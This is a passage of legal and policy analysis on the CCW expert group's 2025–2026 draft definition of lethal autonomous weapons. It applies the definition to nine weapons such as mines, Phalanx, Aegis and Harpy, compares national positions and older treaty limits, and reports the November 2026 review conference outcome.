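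The distinction between a "specific group of targets", which takes a system outside the definition, and a "set of potential targets", which does not, may also be hard to apply. Twelve tanks that a drone has just filmed on a road are clearly a specific group. All the tanks of one type in a province are a set of potential targets. An officer who orders an attack on "the armoured battalion in this valley" six hours after last seeing it could describe the target either way.

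### High bars and low ones

Paragraph 25 is much broader than the descriptions several military powers had put forward. British doctrine once reserved "autonomous" for machines that could understand higher-level intent, which no weapon could do. By 2022 Britain had changed its position and joined the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea in a paper that linked the GGE's three functions with "or".

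China set the bar even higher in a 2018 paper for the GGE. It listed five basic features of LAWS:

- They carry enough payload to kill.
- They operate without human intervention or control during the whole task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill and maim regardless of conditions and targets.
- They can learn from their surroundings and expand their functions beyond what people expect.

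None of the nine weapons set out at the start has the fifth feature. The drifting contact mine comes closest, since it arguably has the other four. Phalanx lacks the third, because its crew can switch it off. In 2022 China used the same features to describe the "unacceptable" autonomous weapons that it was willing to ban, and classed as acceptable those that people could suspend at any time. China could therefore support a ban without giving up any weapon that an army was likely to want.

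Russia's papers defined lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) as unmanned equipment "other than ordnance". On an ordinary reading, that excludes mines, missiles and probably loitering munitions, however capable their sensors are.

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons broadly, as any weapon that selects and engages one or more targets without human intervention. In 2015 it explained that selecting included searching, detecting and tracking, and that attacking included intercepting, so the definition covered missile defences from the beginning. But the ICRC has proposed prohibiting only some autonomous weapons, mainly those that target people, and restricting the rest.

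A government that defines LAWS very narrowly can propose a complete ban, while an organisation that defines them broadly has to say which ones armies may keep. Paragraph 25 defines them broadly, with the added condition about loss of life. The ICRC called the July version of the paragraph a "workable and principled definition" and urged governments not to narrow it.

### The nine weapons under the new text

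The table applies the adopted sentence to the nine weapons, and shows where the June exclusion would change the result.

| Weapon | Result | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting naval mine | Probably out | It reacts to a touch, and does not identify or select |
| Tripwire mine | Probably out | Any disturbance of the wire sets it off, so there is no profile to match |
| Command-detonated directional charge | Out | It cannot fire without human intervention |
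| Top-attack anti-vehicle mine | Disputed | It identifies vehicles by their noise and vibration, but some governments would leave all mines to other rules |
| Sensor-fuzed artillery shell | Disputed | Its submunitions identify and select, but the June exclusion would apply if the crew had determined a specific group of vehicles |
| Homing missile | Out if it can attack only the target its crew chose, otherwise disputed | "Selecting" and "capable of", together with the June exclusion |
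| Phalanx | In | Its automatic mode makes it capable of all three functions, and it can shoot down crewed aircraft |
| Aegis | In | In Auto-Special it launches at contacts that no person has chosen individually |
| Harpy loitering munition | In | It picks any radar that matches its library, and can kill the people operating the radar |

No treaty has directly addressed the three weapons that the draft definition clearly covers. The mines that the older treaties regulate either fall outside the definition or are disputed cases. The draft definition therefore overlaps very little with the older ones, although all of them deal with weapons that strike after people have stopped controlling them.

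The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts the sensor-fuzed shells SMArt and BONUS partly because each submunition can detect and engage a single target object. Under paragraph 25 of the newer text, the same ability is a reason to regulate them. The two results are compatible because the older treaty deals with wide-area explosions and duds, while the newer text deals with who chooses the target.

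The December and June drafts stated that setting parameters does not take a system outside the description. This largely answers Britain's 2018 argument that Phalanx only detects targets fitting its controller's parameters. Under that wording, it is hard to see what else would exclude Phalanx. Some delegations worried in March 2026 that the text would cover weapons already in service, but their examples were fire-and-forget and homing missiles.

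Navies could accept this because the accompanying rules would still let them use the gun. Most of the prohibitions in the drafts cover weapons or attacks that humanitarian law already forbids. The ICRC asked for additions partly so that the text would not "merely restate" existing law. If the rules become stricter in later talks, governments that own missile defences will probably ask for an exemption. The December draft allowed for one by mentioning the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and Italy suggested in August that governments should settle any such exclusion in later negotiations.

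### Whether mines count

UNODA counts landmines as weapons with autonomous functions, but Sari reports that many in the GGE regard mines and booby-traps as outside the group's subject, both because of how mines work and because of the rules that already apply to them.

The first reason, that a mine merely reacts, applies to a tripwire mine but not to the POM-3 or the PTKM-1R. Both meet the September 2025 definition of identification as well as a Harpy does. Both can only fire or not fire, but the same is true of a Harpy that has found a single radar.

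The June exclusion would not cover these mines either. A soldier who lays a top-attack mine beside a road does not determine which vehicle it will attack, and may not know whether one will come.

The second reason comes from a 2025 working paper in which the United States observed that the GGE had not focused on mines and booby-traps, for which Amended Protocol II "already provides a sound legal framework". This argument has some merit, because the Protocol has detailed rules on timers, fences and records, and a second set of rules for the same objects could contradict them.

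But the Protocol's rules on anti-vehicle mines are loose, and the United States itself spent years trying to tighten them. The Protocol also does not cover anti-ship mines, so the argument fails for the torpedo-releasing sea mines that Crootof counts as autonomous weapons.

Excluding all mines from the definition is still probably easier politically. If the definition covered top-attack mines, the GGE would in effect reopen the talks on vehicle mines that collapsed in 2006, and several of the same governments would have a veto. A narrower exclusion would leave out mines that respond only to contact, pressure or a pulled wire. The definition would still cover mines that match a target's signature, and the new rules would apply to them in addition to the Protocol's. This would classify mines by how they work, which the name "mine" no longer reliably indicates.

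### Old limits without the numbers

The drafters borrowed more from the older treaties for their rules than for their definition. The clearest examples are in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the full draft of 18 December. It proposed that states limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements a system can undertake by itself. It also called for a way to deactivate the system in time "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization.

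Nearly all of these limits have a predecessor in the older treaties. The limit on duration resembles the one-hour limit for drifting mines in 1907 and the 30-day limit for self-destructing mines in 1996. The limit on target type resembles the Ottawa Convention's distinction between people and vehicles, and the limit on the number of engagements resembles the limit of fewer than ten submunitions in a shell. The draft would also let states keep systems incapable of lawful use, but only for training and developing countermeasures, and only in the minimum quantity necessary. This is close to what the Convention on Cluster Munitions allows for banned munitions.

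The draft, however, set no numerical limits on duration, area or number of engagements. Its test was whether those responsible could adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects. This is much harder for an inspector to check than whether a shell holds nine submunitions or ten.

This is defensible because the older figures each applied to one kind of weapon, whereas the draft had to cover both Phalanx and Harpy. A limit of ten engagements would not constrain a Harpy, which can attack only once, but it could stop a Phalanx from engaging an eleventh missile, which might then sink the ship. Amended Protocol II dealt with a smaller version of this problem by setting different limits for different types of mine. Negotiators could do the same here, but they would have to agree on categories, which would return them to arguing about what counts as a missile and what counts as a drone.

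The number of engagements also depends on how one reads the definition. A swarm of 20 Kargu-2 drones can make 20 engagements if it counts as one "combination" operating together, but if each drone is a separate system, each makes only one and the limit has no effect. A government that wanted to avoid the limit would argue that the swarm is 20 separate systems, even if one program assigned all the targets.

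The words "and/or" weaken the rule on switching systems off. Amended Protocol II requires scattered anti-personnel mines to have both self-destruction and a back-up, but under the December draft a radio command to stop would have been enough. Such a command works only while the radio link holds, and armies want autonomy largely because enemies jam those links. A loitering munition that has lost contact needs a timer or a battery that runs out, much as drifting mines did under the 1907 Hague rules.

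The draft's "defined perimeter" is another loose adaptation. The Protocol requires soldiers to mark the perimeter of a minefield on land and keep civilians out. The December draft confined the weapon to an area but did not require anyone to keep civilians out. That omission is understandable for an area of hundreds of square kilometres behind enemy lines, but it means the perimeter protects only people outside it. The same paragraph would have restricted use to "military objects", a restriction the ICRC cites as a forerunner of its own proposed limit.

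Some of the draft's rules have no counterpart in the older treaties. The December draft said that a system must not significantly change its own mission parameters, including through machine learning, without human intervention. By July, according to the ICRC, the text also required systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Earlier negotiators did not need such rules because a mine's trigger does not change after the mine is laid.

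On 31 August, Nigeria still counted limits on targets and operating parameters, and timely deactivation or neutralization, among the draft's essential provisions. The chair later described the adopted report only in general terms, saying it contained measures for control and human judgement and for reducing risk at each stage of a system's life. Because Austria complained about deletions, the individual limits in the December draft are best treated as proposals that governments took seriously for a long time and that may return.

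### The review conference of November 2026

The GGE sent its report to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. The group recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Thirty-nine parties, including Brazil, France, Germany and Pakistan, had said in August that the June text was a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. Austria told the preparatory meeting that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve the remaining disagreements.

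Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference, which ran a day over, into Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final document. Governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Jurist, the GGE will draft it in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

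The positions of the main governments had changed little:

- **United States:** it favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions.
- **Russia:** it maintained that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. In September it had also said that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control.
- **China:** in September it supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to all.
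- **Britain:** it wanted a new mandate that would keep the consensus together, and praised the CCW as the right place for the work.
- **Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama:** they led the call for a binding protocol.

*'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report published by The News International, puts the number of countries that backed binding rules at around 100 and lists Israel among the opponents. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. If all 98 were CCW members and voted that way, they would make up about 77% of the 128 members, well above the two-thirds majority that could adopt text in Oslo in 1997 and Dublin in 2008. But the CCW works by consensus, so even that majority could not adopt a text over another member's objection.

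The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That is fair, since the group has moved from discussing elements of an instrument to drafting one, but any member can still block the draft or insist that it remain voluntary.

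The definition is likely to come under more pressure now. In September, governments agreed on a broad description before they knew its legal consequences. Over the next two years they will have to attach rules to it, and each government will look again at which of its own weapons the description covers.
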